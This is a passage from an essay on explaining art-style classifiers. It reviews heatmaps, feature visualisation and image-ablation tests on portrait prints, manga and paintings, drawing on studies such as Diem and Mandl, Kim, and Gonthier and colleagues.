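A study of portrait prints shows how much interpretation can go into reading a heatmap of artistic style. In *Automatic Classification of Portraits* (2023), Diem and Mandl trained a ResNet50 and a vision transformer to identify which of ten printmakers made a portrait, using the collection of the Herzog August Library in Wolfenbüttel. The ResNet named the right maker for 46.13% of the test images and the transformer for 87.09%. Diem and Mandl say they trained both models from scratch on 1,120 portraits. The transformer's score is surprisingly high for such a small training set, since transformers usually need far more data.

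The ResNet's Grad-CAM maps highlighted clothing, background and the printed frame around the portrait. Diem and Mandl suggest the network was responding to the texture of the printing technique, which is easiest to see in the background. The transformer's maps covered everything around the sitter in an early layer and almost only the sitter in a late one.

To support the idea about technique, they compared accuracy across techniques on the full collection, including the training images. The ResNet correctly classified 93.55% of the wood engravings but only 42.78% of the copper engravings. However, Tobias Stimmer was the only one of the ten artists who made wood engravings, and the only one of the nine with dated works who was active in the late sixteenth century. The sitters' collars might therefore identify his prints as easily as the technique does. Technique alone also can't explain how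 the ResNet recognised 83.47% of Matthias van Somer's portraits, because nearly all of them are copper engravings, which eight of the ten artists made.

The transformer's maps can be read in at least as many ways. Diem and Mandl mention the artist's own style, the social class of the clients, and the period's conventions for depicting people. All three would produce heat on the sitter, and so would the texture of the engraved lines on the face.

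The two sets of maps also came from different methods. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a class score. The transformer's attention maps don't use a class score; they average the weights with which the model combines information from different image patches. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, left attention maps out of her comparison of heatmap methods because earlier research had found that attention weights correlate only weakly with relevance to the decision. The contrast between technique and sitter may therefore come partly from the difference in heatmap methods.

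Diem and Mandl wrote that the ResNet was "possibly" picking out the structures of the printing technique. Three years later, Fanelli and colleagues dropped the "possibly" when they summarised the result, saying that the convolutional network concentrates on printing-technique textures.

### Heatmaps for words

Recent work on art and heatmaps mostly concerns vision-language models, which let researchers request a heatmap for a word instead of a fixed class. Schneider tested seven heatmap methods on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. She ran six of them, including Grad-CAM, on a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, and the seventh, LeGrad, on a version with a transformer.

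She first checked whether the maps located marked objects in two collections of religious and mythological art, counting an overlap of at least 30% as a success. Grad-CAM succeeded for 27% of the objects in one collection and 14% in the other. CLIP Surgery, a method designed for this model, succeeded for 52% and 29%. Each method was scored at the threshold that suited it best.

33 participants, most with basic training in art history, marked the regions of seven artworks that they considered relevant to words such as "snake" or "bridge". They then ranked the seven heatmaps by how well each matched the regions they had marked. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and another method, ScoreCAM, ranked highest, while Grad-CAM and two close relatives ranked near the bottom. Schneider used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, to measure how far the participants agreed. W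 was 0.83 for the flowers in Monet's *Japanese Footbridge* and 0.71 for the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve*, but low for "lustful" in a painting of a musician by Bartholomeus van der Helst.

These rankings measure plausibility, because the participants compared the maps with their own markings and not with anything CLIP had done. None of the fourteen words was a style term. "Lustful" is perhaps the closest, because it is a quality of the whole picture that viewers have to interpret. I expect "Mannerist" would divide people similarly.

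Schneider also points out that a heatmap cannot recover a concept that the model has failed to encode. For the word "thief" in Antonello da Messina's *Calvary*, two methods weakly marked both men crucified beside Christ, and another marked only the feet of one of them. She concludes that CLIP has no stable visual concept of a thief that carries over to such scenes. This makes diffuse maps harder to interpret in general. If the map for "Mannerism" covers a whole painting, the evidence may be spread throughout the painting, or the model may not have encoded a useful concept of Mannerism.

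Fanelli and colleagues prompted Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model that generates text, to describe the content and style of the 1,000 most-viewed paintings on WikiArt, and made a heatmap for each word it produced. Their method, the Token Activation Map, first measures how strongly each patch of the image aligns with the word. It then subtracts an estimate of what earlier words in the sentence contributed, so that the map for "rider" does not just repeat the map for "horse". They averaged the maps of the words in each phrase and sorted 12,878 phrases by type.

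The entropy of each map, treated as a probability distribution, measures how spread out it is. Entropy is scaled so that 1 means perfectly even and 0 means all in one patch. Phrases about style averaged 0.965 and phrases about concrete objects 0.953. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it held up among phrases of equal length, so it did not arise from averaging more words. On a grid of 1,000 patches, an entropy of 0.953 corresponds to an even spread over about 720 patches, and 0.965 to about 785. The hottest tenth of the patches held 30% of the total for objects and 26% for style.

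The expected contrast exists in this model, but it is far weaker than the contrast between a muzzle and a page of hatching, perhaps partly because the maps are blurry even for objects. These maps also come from a model writing a description. When it writes "loose brushwork", the phrase may name what the model used, but it might have written the same phrase about any painting it took for a Monet.

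The model often named an artist without being asked, and about 82% of those names were correct. Neither the spread of the map nor its total strength distinguished correct names from wrong ones. The share of evidence that came from the image rather than the preceding text was slightly higher for correct names (0.93 against 0.85), but this difference was too weak to be a reliable check. This matters for attribution because a viewer might expect a wrong name to come with an odd-looking map.

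### What people learn from heatmaps

If a heatmap helps people understand a classifier, they should be able to predict what the classifier will do with a new picture. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 participants and a VGG16 that recognised objects in photographs. For each of 14 new images, participants saw 12 similar examples and the network's results for them, then predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in the new image. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network to the pixels.

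Participants with heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for those without, a difference that barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Both groups did worse than someone who always answered "yes" would have, because the network reported the animal in ten of the fourteen images, four of them mistakenly. Participants did not know this proportion, but the comparison suggests they had learned little.

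The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people talked about. Participants were asked which features they thought mattered, and 84% of those named by people with heatmaps were things a map could highlight, such as ears and legs. The figure was 55% for people without heatmaps, who mentioned colour and background more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that a heatmap cannot attribute properties such as colour and contrast to particular pixels, and may lead people to neglect them. Their images were photographs of animals, for which ears and legs are reasonable guesses. When a network classifies style, properties like colour and contrast could decide the label.

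Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for image classification and similar tasks. Of the 47 that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 70% found no effect in at least one, and 30% found that heatmaps made people perform worse. Many studies fall into more than one of these groups. The choice of heatmap method mattered less than the task. Heatmaps helped when people needed to know where the network had found its evidence, but were of little use when the location did not make clear what that evidence was.

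In one study from the review, heatmaps helped people learn how a network distinguished two very similar kinds of leaf, but did not help them understand why a network confused two similar species of fox. In another, people could name the class of a picture from its highlighted segments when a single object defined the class. They had more trouble when the class depended on relations between objects or on the whole scene, and many styles resemble classes of this kind.

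Heatmaps were most consistently useful for detecting biases, such as reliance on the background. They also made people more willing to accept the network's answer, including when it was wrong. Several studies also showed people what the network had detected in the hot areas, for example with similar patches from other images, and in all of them this worked better than a heatmap alone.

### What a reader may conclude

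Suppose the heatmap of a comic page is hot over the signature and cold everywhere else. If the network averages its last feature maps, or if the map comes from HiResCAM, the reader can conclude that activity around the signature supplied most of the positive evidence for this score. The map can't locate that evidence more precisely, because each cell of the grid responds to a large patch of the page. Such a heatmap is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, and covering the signature would show whether the score depends on it. One page is not enough to judge the classifier, so the reader should also look at pages it got wrong.

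If the map is warm all over, and the values before rescaling confirm it, no small region dominates the positive evidence. This does not show that the network uses the artist's hatching, because scanner grain and the tint of old paper cover a page just as evenly. Heatmaps are therefore good at exposing a shortcut in a corner of the image but poor at exposing one that comes from digitisation, which may be the greater danger for a style classifier.

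The wording of a caption can distinguish these conclusions. A suitable heatmap can support "The marked areas raised the score for Tim Sale". "The network recognised Sale's inking" also names the property the network used, which requires evidence beyond the heatmap.

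## Generating images that show what the network's units respond to

Feature visualisation is one way to look for the property that a heatmap doesn't identify when it marks a region of a picture. A program generates a new picture that strongly activates a chosen channel, and people try to see what the channel responds to. If the picture generated for a channel that raises the score for Tim Sale were full of brushed black shadows, that would be at least some evidence for a caption about his inking.

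### From noise to an image

The method resembles training with the roles reversed, because the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Gatys and colleagues did much the same when they turned noise into wallpaper made from a painting, but they had a painting to match. Here the only aim is a high activation. The program starts with an image $I$ of random noise, runs it through the network and calculates the mean activation of channel $k$ over its $N$ positions:

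$$a_k(I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}F_k(x,y)$$

It then works out how a small change to each pixel would affect this mean, moves every pixel a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises it, and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times:

$$I \leftarrow I + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial I}$$

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that this rule is only guaranteed to find a local maximum, so different starting noise may produce a different image.

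Averaging a channel's activation over all positions affects what the images look like. For example, a channel might apply a filter with weights −1, 0 and +1 to a single row of eight pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and set negative results to zero. The channel is then active wherever the pixel on the right is brighter than the pixel on the left.

| Row of pixels | Activations at the six positions | Mean |
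|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0.33 |
| 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0.67 |

No row of eight pixels scores higher than the striped one. On real comic pages, this channel might respond mainly to the edges of panels, but its generated image would still be stripes, because repeating a pattern raises the mean. A generated image full of texture is therefore weak evidence that a channel responds to texture.

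Without further constraints, the generated images often look like static, so researchers add regularisation to steer the result towards images that people can read. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) lists several forms, such as blurring the image during the process or requiring the pattern to survive small shifts. Another common form subtracts a penalty for total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The single edge above has a total variation of 1 and the stripes have 3. If the penalty is 0.1 times the total variation, the stripes still score higher, by 0.37 to 0.23. If it is 0.2 times, the edge scores higher, by 0.13 to 0.07. The same channel can therefore produce a texture or an edge, depending on the penalty weight the researcher chooses.

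### Eight manga volumes

Kim's *Feature visualization in comic artist classification using deep neural networks* (2019) was an early attempt to apply feature visualisation to artistic style. Kim took eight volumes of manga from a public collection, each by a different artist, and trained a convolutional network from scratch to name the artist. The network was a modified AlexNet, one of the simplest well-known designs, with five convolutional layers and greyscale input. Kim trained one version on whole pages and another on single panels, which software extracted from the pages and cropped to the central 256 by 256 pixels.

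Kim measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of pages assigned to an artist that are by that artist) with recall (the share of the artist's pages that the network finds). A perfect score is 1. The last column below is an average calculated from Kim's scores for the individual artists.

| Input | Images | Mean F1, eight artists | F1, four-cell manga | Mean F1, other seven |
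|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pages | 1,330 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Single panels | 1,417 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

One volume, a four-cell manga (a format with a fixed sequence of four panels), was the easiest to recognise in both experiments. The format probably explains much of its high score on whole pages, but the panel version was not given whole pages. Kim suggests that the software extracted these panels more cleanly than the others, in which case the network may have been recognising how the images were prepared as much as how they were drawn.

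Kim attributes the drop from 0.84 to 0.48 mainly to the loss of page layout. That is plausible, but the middle of one panel also contains less drawing than a page, which could explain part of the drop. Experiments that alter manga pages test Kim's explanation more directly.

Kim generated the images by starting from greyscale noise and updating it 20,000 times for each channel. The first layer produced fine, dense patterns. In the following layers, the textures became bolder and more complicated, and towards the end only broad textures remained. No faces, figures or speech balloons appeared in any layer, whereas the upper layers of an object-recognition network often produce recognisable parts of objects. Kim's explanation is that each artist draws many different things, so no particular shape identifies a class.

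Kim concluded that the detected features "diverge strongly from the actual aesthetic elements" and that they nevertheless represent the basis of the classifier effectively.

### What the textures are evidence of

Kim's experiment gives limited support to the conclusion's claims about the network and about manga style. No readers or artists compared the generated images with the drawings, so the divergence is Kim's own impression. It is also unclear what the network learned to recognise. Each artist contributed one volume and Kim assigned pages to training and testing at random, so the artist and the book were the same label, as they were for most authors in Laubrock and Dubray's smaller study. The network's features might differ from the artist's style because the task never required the network to learn that style.

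*Style or Signature?* (2026) describes a similar problem with art movements. It tested representations from four pretrained image encoders and found that they strongly encode who painted a picture, so a classifier can identify the right movement by recognising the painter. To prevent this, it compared each painter's works only with works by other painters. The equivalent for Kim would have been to test on a different book by the same artist, but the dataset of eight volumes did not allow this.

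The network's mistakes suggest that it uses at least one cue that has little to do with drawing, the amount of text. In the panel experiment, most of the errors for one shonen (boys') manga were panels that the network assigned to two other volumes. In Kim's examples, the panels assigned to one of these volumes have complicated action lines, and those assigned to the other have a lot of text. The second volume contains more text than the rest of the dataset. Someone could check this cue on new pages, whereas the generated textures suggested nothing as specific.

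The lack of objects in the images does not show that the network ignored objects. The filter and pooling sizes imply that each position in Kim's fifth layer covers 140 by 140 pixels of a 300-by-400-pixel page, enough to include a face or the corner where several panels meet. But the program maximised a mean over all positions, and the algorithm Kim sets out includes no regularisation. Görgün and colleagues found that repetitive patterns appear even when more refined versions of the method are applied to networks that recognise objects. The repetition in the manga images may therefore come from the method.

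The images are also unsuited to showing page layout. In Kim's network, as in the original VGG-19, the layer after the last feature maps has a separate weight for each position, so the network could have used layout there. But Kim generated images only for the convolutional layers, using each channel's mean activation, which doesn't depend on where on the page the channel is active. This may explain why the page and panel versions produced almost the same images even though the page version's F1 score was much higher.

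### How training on art changes the channels

A larger experiment on paintings shows that the images are easier or harder to read depending on how the network was trained. In *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020) started with InceptionV1, a 22-layer convolutional network trained on photographs of objects. They fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 80,000 WikiArt images in 25 styles. They then generated images for the same channels before and after fine-tuning and collected the 100 paintings that activated each channel most.

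The early layers hardly changed. In the middle layers, some channels adapted to paintings. One came to respond to red and blue drapery and another to blue mountains. The generated image for a third changed from a flower-like shape to the pediment of a house. The real paintings were consistent with these interpretations, since the top 100 for the drapery channel contained figures in blue dresses, such as Mary, and the top 100 for the pediment channel contained buildings in perspective. Another channel already responded to arches and came to respond to larger ones. Of its top 100 paintings, 46 were the same before and after.

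Drapery and pediments are mostly content, although the network classifies style. The channels that respond to them could still be useful for this task because Renaissance painters depicted both often. The experiment does not show how much these channels contributed to any classification.

When shown real artworks, one channel in the late layers responded most strongly to Japanese *ukiyo-e* prints and another to Early Renaissance, High Renaissance and Mannerist paintings, but a viewer could not have guessed these groupings from the generated images. The image for the Renaissance channel contained, at most, hints of a green tree, a blue sky and some drapery.

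Gonthier and colleagues measured the grouping with the entropy of the styles in each top 100:

$$H = -\frac{1}{H_{\max}}\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of paintings from style $c$ and $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy possible. As with the entropy of heatmaps, 0 means complete concentration (here, in one style) and 1 means a perfectly even spread. An equal division among three styles gives 0.34. From about the middle of the network onwards, the average fell with depth. The late channels had thus become more specific to styles, though people could not see the basis for this in the generated images.

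They also trained the same design from scratch on the paintings. It classified 45% of the test paintings correctly, compared with 55% for the fine-tuned network, and the images from its middle and late layers were much harder to interpret. Some of its channels still responded strongly to a single style, such as ukiyo-e. When the researchers kept the early layers from the photograph-trained network and trained the rest from scratch, accuracy rose to 50%, and the images for some channels clearly showed drapery or checkerboards.

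This comparison matters for Kim's conclusion because Kim also trained from scratch, on only about 1,060 pages. Gonthier and colleagues got obscure images when they trained from scratch, even with tens of thousands of paintings. A manga classifier built on a network that already recognises objects might produce legible faces or speech balloons. Even if it did, Kim's original classifier might also have been using faces, but without making them recognisable in its generated images.

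Repeating the training can also change what a channel responds to. Gonthier and colleagues fine-tuned the network twice with each of five sets of training settings. After one run, one channel responded to houses. After another run with the same settings, its top images were colourful flowers and buildings. After a run with different settings, it responded only to black-and-white images. A claim such as "this channel detects houses" therefore applies to one trained copy of the network, not to the design or the dataset. The researchers also warn that they chose their most legible examples and that some channels cannot be interpreted.

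### Images that need interpretation

Offert, a digital humanities researcher, argues in *Images of Image Machines. Visual Interpretability in Computer Vision for Art* (Offert, 2018) that generated images do not directly show what a network has learned. He describes each image as one of many that would activate the same unit. In his view, the program's choices already interpret the network, and the viewer then interprets the result. He still proposes that art historians study large sets of these images alongside the original pictures and treat the strangeness of the generated images as material for interpretation.

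His example is a network trained on photographs and then fine-tuned to distinguish portraits, landscapes and still lifes, which it did with 95% accuracy. The generated image for "portrait" contained faces and, unexpectedly, drapery. The training picture with the highest portrait score was Moretto da Brescia's *Christ with an Angel*, which includes two faces and three prominent pieces of cloth. *Towards Open Computer Vision Methods* (2020), which extends this work, claims that feature visualisation can reveal features that heatmap-style methods cannot detect. That the network uses drapery to recognise portraits is a good hypothesis, and few people would have thought of it without the generated image. But because Moretto's painting contains both faces and cloth, its high score does not show whether the network relied on one or both.

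Scholars in the digital humanities have since described a trade-off between how legible these images are and how closely they reflect the network. An unregularised image may look like static because the channel responds to patterns that mean nothing to people. Smoothing makes the image recognisable by adding human expectations about what pictures look like. An art historian who sees drapery in the result therefore has to ask how much of it came from the smoothing.

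Görgün and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that use a generator, a separate network trained to produce realistic images. These methods change the generator's input instead of the pixels, so every result looks natural, but it is unclear which parts reflect the network under study. A generator trained on manga might produce a complete page for a channel that responds only to patches of black.

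Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether generated images activate a network in the same way as natural ones. If an image generated for "cat" represents cats, it should activate many of the same units across the layers as photographs of cats do. They found that networks trained on photographs process generated images largely along different paths. They also built networks that classified photographs almost as before, but whose units yielded arbitrary pictures, including the *Mona Lisa*, when images were generated for them. The result for ordinary networks matters more for the study of art classifiers, because a generated texture could strongly activate a hatching channel by a route that no scanned page would take. Few people who study these classifiers need to worry about deliberate tampering.

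### Clearer images, but seldom of art

VITAL, a recent method from Görgün and colleagues, deals with some of these problems by matching the distribution of activations in real images instead of seeking the highest mean. For each channel, it sorts the activations of the generated image and of the reference images by size and reduces the difference between the two lists. Activations of 8, 0, 0, 0 and of 2, 2, 2, 2 have the same mean, but their sorted lists differ by 6, 2, 2 and 2. VITAL therefore discourages a pattern that fills the whole picture if the channel is active in only one spot in real images, but allows the pattern to repeat if it appears everywhere in them, as hatching does on some pages. It also gives less weight to activity that is irrelevant to the chosen unit, such as responses to grass behind a bird.

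*VITAL* presents images of object classes that are much easier to recognise than those from older methods, for both convolutional networks and transformers. However, the method takes its statistics from selected real images, so a shortcut those images share could appear in the result. Görgün and colleagues also acknowledge that all the methods they compared, including their own, handle complex spatial arrangements poorly, which would be a problem for comic pages.

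Another approach is to change one unit's activation and see how a realistic image changes. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) connected convolutional networks to StyleGAN-XL, a generator of object photographs. ("Style" here refers to the internal code that controls each generated image, not artistic style.) They fitted a linear map from the activations in a network's second-to-last layer to the generator's input, then raised or lowered one unit at a time. A sequence of images in which only the density of the hatching changed would reveal much more about a channel than a single texture could. But producing one would require a generator that can vary the hatching of a comic page without changing anything else, and the map was trained on object photographs.

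Other researchers edit an existing picture until the classifier changes its answer. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and tests it on photographs of objects and faces. It first uses heatmap-style methods to find the essential region to edit. When a style covers the whole page, the heatmap is again uniformly warm and doesn't single out a region. But diffusion models can save some work, since an earlier editing method required training a new generator for every classifier, according to *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024).

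Few studies, if any, seem to have applied these newer methods to art-style classifiers. The generated images have become easier to recognise when a unit responds to an object, but there is little evidence yet that they make a property of style easier to name. Recent work on art tends to use real pictures instead. *Conducting Stylistic Analysis of Paintings through an Art-History Agent* (2026), for example, interprets the internal directions of a transformer by retrieving the paintings that align most closely with them, and Limpijankit and colleagues used patches of real artworks to interpret the concepts in their VLMs.

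### How to name a channel

It is best to start with several channels, including some chosen at random, so that the conclusions do not depend on the most attractive image. Generating several images per channel from different noise shows which patterns recur. Images from an untrained copy of the network, which Gonthier and colleagues also produced, are a useful control because any pattern in them comes from the network's design and the image-generation method rather than from anything learned from art.

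Two channels can respond to different things even if the images generated for them look alike. Two channels in the first layer of Kim's network produced similar textures from noise. When Kim started from a comic page instead and updated it 200 times, one channel brought out horizontal lines and the other diagonal ones.

The next step is to look at the real pictures that activate each channel most and count how many books or artists they come from. Each volume in Kim's dataset has between 126 and 182 pages, so if a channel had learned to recognise one book, the 100 pages that activate it most could all come from that book. A channel that responds to hatching should respond strongly to hatched pages from several books. Looking at the pages that activate the channel weakly also helps, because "hatching" is the wrong name for the channel if those pages are just as heavily hatched.

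A name proposed for a channel should predict how the channel responds to new pictures. Kim measured another first-layer channel on one page from each of three artists, with scores of 95, 62 and 22, and observed that the channel emphasised dark areas. Three pages are too few to confirm this. A better test would use many pairs of new pages, each pair from the same book, with one page darker than the other. If the channel's response is unrelated to darkness, the darker page should score higher in about half the pairs. Further pairs could separate darkness from similar properties, for instance by comparing a page with large areas of solid black to one with the same amount of ink in fine lines.

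A channel's label may correctly describe what it responds to even if the channel is irrelevant to the classification. Kim found a channel that responded strongly to the pages of all three artists and suggested that it captured common attributes that contribute to the classification. But if it responds equally strongly to all three, it cannot by itself help the network tell them apart. One can test whether a channel matters by setting its output to zero and measuring how the difference between two artists' scores changes.

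## Testing a suspected cue by altering the image

Setting a channel to zero tests that channel, but someone has to find it first. A person who already suspects a cue can change the image instead of the network. This is ablation of the input, and it works on any classifier whose scores are available, even without access to its channels.

Suppose someone suspects that a network distinguishes illustrator A from illustrator B by hatching. They need a definition of hatching that another person could apply. They then make a second version of each page that differs only in that cue, for example by replacing every hatched area with flat grey of the same average darkness. Before running the network, they write down their prediction that $s_A - s_B$, the score for A minus the score for B, should fall on A's pages. They measure the change on many pages, preferably from books left out of training.

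Researchers also need a control: an equally large alteration that leaves the hatching intact. A faint tint over the page might work if they adjust it to change the pixels by the same average amount as removing the hatching did. If removing the hatching lowers the difference by 1.2 and the tint lowers it by 0.3, only the remaining 0.9 counts as evidence that the network uses hatching. Trying several controls helps because the tint might itself affect a cue.

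### How much of the cue to remove

Suppose a page is divided into 16 patches and the score for a class is 3 times the mean activation of one channel. The score is 3 whether the cue is spread evenly, with an activation of 1 in every patch, or confined to one patch, with an activation of 16 there and 0 elsewhere. Masking a patch sets its activation to zero.

| Patches masked | Score if the cue is spread evenly | Score if the cue is in one of the masked patches |
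|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0 |

The network depends on the channel equally whether the cue is local or spread out, but masking one patch makes the spread-out cue look almost irrelevant. If a rival class has a constant score of 2, masking the patch that contains a local cue is enough to change the label, but it takes six masked patches when the cue is spread evenly.

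The problem is worse in a network that uses the highest activation instead of the mean. If the cue is spread evenly, masking 15 of the 16 patches would still leave the score at 3. Testing a cue that covers the page therefore requires removing it from the whole page at once, or from more and more patches until the score changes.

### What each alteration removes

Most tests of style classifiers use one of five simple alterations, all of which have side effects.

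| Alteration | Cue it targets | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Converting to greyscale | Colour | Neighbouring colours of equal brightness merge, so the edge between them disappears |
| Blurring | Texture and fine line | Outlines soften too |
| Cutting into patches and shuffling them | Layout and large shapes | The joins form new straight edges |
| Masking the signature | The signature | The mask has its own edges and hides the paint beneath |
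| Cropping the borders | Margins, frames and binding shadows | Resizing the cropped picture enlarges every stroke |

Cropping 5% from each side leaves 90% of the width, so stretching the result back to the network's input size makes every stroke 11% larger and the hatching coarser by the same proportion. Covering the border with plain paper colour avoids this.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects on 800 photographs from the ImageNet dataset. They used two measures for texture and two for shape, with the unaltered photograph scoring 1 on each. Gaussian blur reduced texture to 0.35 and shape to 0.66. A bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only where they are similar, reduced texture to 0.52 and shape to 0.80. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid of patches left texture at 1.00 and reduced shape to 0.18.

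These figures might not hold for comics. Every pen stroke is an edge, so a filter designed to preserve edges may also preserve some of the hatching. Anyone who uses such a filter on drawings should repeat the measurements on drawings.

### Signatures and other shortcuts

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts a well-known case in object recognition, in which a classifier learned to recognise horses by a watermark in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs in a standard dataset. The watermark resembles an artist's signature on a painting. When researchers removed it, the classifier failed. This behaviour is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), was reading the questioners' faces.

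Before masking a signature, it is worth checking whether it reaches the network, because many programs keep only the centre of each picture. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a VGG16 that recognised cartons partly by watermarks in the middle of the photographs. Timestamps and web addresses near the edge were unlikely to become shortcuts, because cropping removed them. Cropping could also remove a signature in the bottom corner of a painting.

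In *Transfer Learning for Artwork Attribution*, Schmitt, Loesch and colleagues (2024) studied signatures by using AlexNet to distinguish Monet's paintings from other artists' work, some of it with a similar style and signature. The network correctly classified 85.6% of crops containing the signature and 82% of crops of the nearby background without it, so the signature added little to what the surrounding paint already provided. However, the two crops show different pieces of canvas. A strict before-and-after test would paint out the signature on a whole picture and leave everything else unchanged.

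Schmitt and colleagues treat the signature as useful evidence, which is reasonable for identifying who painted the picture. But the signature is a shortcut when someone presents the result as recognition of Monet's style.

Some shortcuts can't be masked because they are spread across the image. For example, a classifier that identifies movements by recognising painters may rely on habits visible all over the canvas. *Style or Signature?* changed the reference set instead of the pictures. It labelled each of 320 paintings by 32 artists according to the five most similar paintings. With CLIP's image encoder, accuracy was 87% when the painter's other works could be among the five and 77% when they were excluded. Accuracy fell by only 4 points for Impressionism but by 20 for Surrealism, to 51%. Surrealism also had the lowest accuracy of the four movements, 50%, with a ResNet-50, the only convolutional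 network tested.

Arshile Gorky's paintings illustrate how a network can classify style by recognizing the artist. CLIP's encoder matched 90% of them to Gorky, but when his other works were unavailable, it matched only 20% to Abstract Expressionism.

A matched control would be useful here too, because removing a painter's other nine works also leaves fewer examples of the movement. Removing nine works by other painters in the same movement would show how much of the drop comes from having fewer examples, which is probably not much.

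### Panel layout in manga

*How Panel Layouts Define Manga*, a study from December 2024, removed nearly everything from the page except the suspected cue, the panel layout. The researchers trained ResNet101, a convolutional network, on 10,122 images of facing pages to identify which of 104 manga works each image came from. They trained separate networks on the original pages, on pages with the characters and text masked, and on drawings of the panel frames alone.

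| Input | Works identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original pages | 87.5% |
| Characters and text masked | 79.7% |
| Panel frames only | 84.3% |

Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time. The masked pages contain more of the original drawing than the bare frames do, yet they gave a worse result. The researchers attribute this to their rectangular masks, which were meant to hide the characters but often covered the panel borders too.

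The result for bare frames makes it more plausible that Kim's panel-trained network scored low because the layout was lost. But a separate network was trained on each version of the pages, so the 84.3% does not show that the network trained on original pages used the frames. That network's heatmaps mainly highlighted characters.

The researchers then tested whether the frames reflected genre or publisher. Accuracy was 20.8% for 12 genres and 12.6% for 12 publishers, compared with 8.3% for guessing. They concluded that layout is specific to the individual work and depends little on genre or publisher. The evidence is weaker than the gap between 84.3% for titles and 20.8% for genres suggests, because the title test used pages from works that were also in the training data, while the genre test used works left out of training. A network that memorised each book's layout would do well on the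 title test and badly on the genre test, even if genre did influence layout. F1 scores also varied widely by genre, with 0.78 for four-panel manga and zero for four other genres.

The heatmaps for the bare frames suggested that the network used the page margins and the gaps between panels. The researchers moved the corners of the panels at random to disturb this spacing. In one version the panels stayed rectangular, and in the other each corner moved independently, which made the panels crooked.

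| Largest shift of a corner | Accuracy, rectangular panels | Accuracy, crooked panels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 67% | 71% |
| 20 units | 53% | 59% |

The researchers suggest that the crooked panels did better because they preserved more of the spacing, and a short calculation supports this. When a panel stays rectangular, both ends of an edge move together. If every shift from −10 to 10 units is equally likely, the edge moves 5 units on average, and the gap beside it changes by that amount along its whole length. If the ends move independently over the same range, the edge tilts and its midpoint moves only 3.3 units on average.

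The two versions are nearly matched controls for each other, since the corners move within the same range but one version preserves more of the spacing. Crooked panels surely look less like ordinary manga, so if strangeness were the main cause of the errors, the network should have made more errors on them.

The margins may still be a shortcut. The distance from a panel to the edge of the image depends partly on how someone trimmed and scanned the book. Moving all the frames on a page together would change the margins without changing the gaps, and would show how much the network depends on each.

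### Colour in paintings

*True Colours* (De Rooij, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, tested how colour affects the classification of WikiArt paintings. It mainly used a vision transformer already trained on photographs, and trained only a final layer to predict artist, style or genre (here the type of subject, such as a landscape). The model then classified each painting in greyscale, with its hues rotated around the colour wheel, and under a semi-transparent layer of a random colour. The table gives the accuracy on all the paintings, including those used in training.

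| Label | Greyscale | Rotated hues | Colour overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | 40.0% | 42.2% | 27.6% |
| Style | 35.5% | 39.6% | 32.8% |
| Genre | 58.4% | 59.1% | 53.6% |

The three tasks have different numbers of classes, so the useful comparison is with each model's accuracy on unaltered paintings. De Rooij found that artist and style accuracy fell considerably more than genre accuracy. Accuracy also fell as the hue rotation increased, from about 65% for artists and 55% for styles at 20 degrees to roughly 40% for both at 100 degrees. A ResNet-50 tested the same way had similar average accuracies, but the detailed results are for the transformer.

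The genre model works as a rough control because it received the same altered images. If the alterations had merely made the paintings look strange, genre classification should have worsened about as much as style classification. The control is imperfect because recognising a landscape is closer to the transformer's original training, so the alterations may affect it less.

The model's accuracy on some classes rose when the paintings were in greyscale, but this can be misleading. The model assigned far too many greyscale paintings to Realism and Romanticism, and a model that gives a label more often will also give it correctly more often. A test should therefore record which labels the altered pictures receive as well as how many are correct.

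Changing the colours hardly affected accuracy for Édouard Léon Cortès. De Rooij suggests that the model may have learned to recognise Cortès's signature, which is clearly visible on the example shown. The thesis did not test this, though masking the signatures would be a simple way to do so.

### Shape against texture

The best-known experiment with altered images made two cues compete. In 2019, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues used the style-transfer method of Gatys and colleagues to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a boat with the texture of a chair. They made 1,280 such images from 160 pictures chosen for shape and 48 chosen for texture, and compared the answers of people and convolutional networks. If $n_s$ answers matched the shape and $n_t$ matched the texture, the shape bias was

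$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

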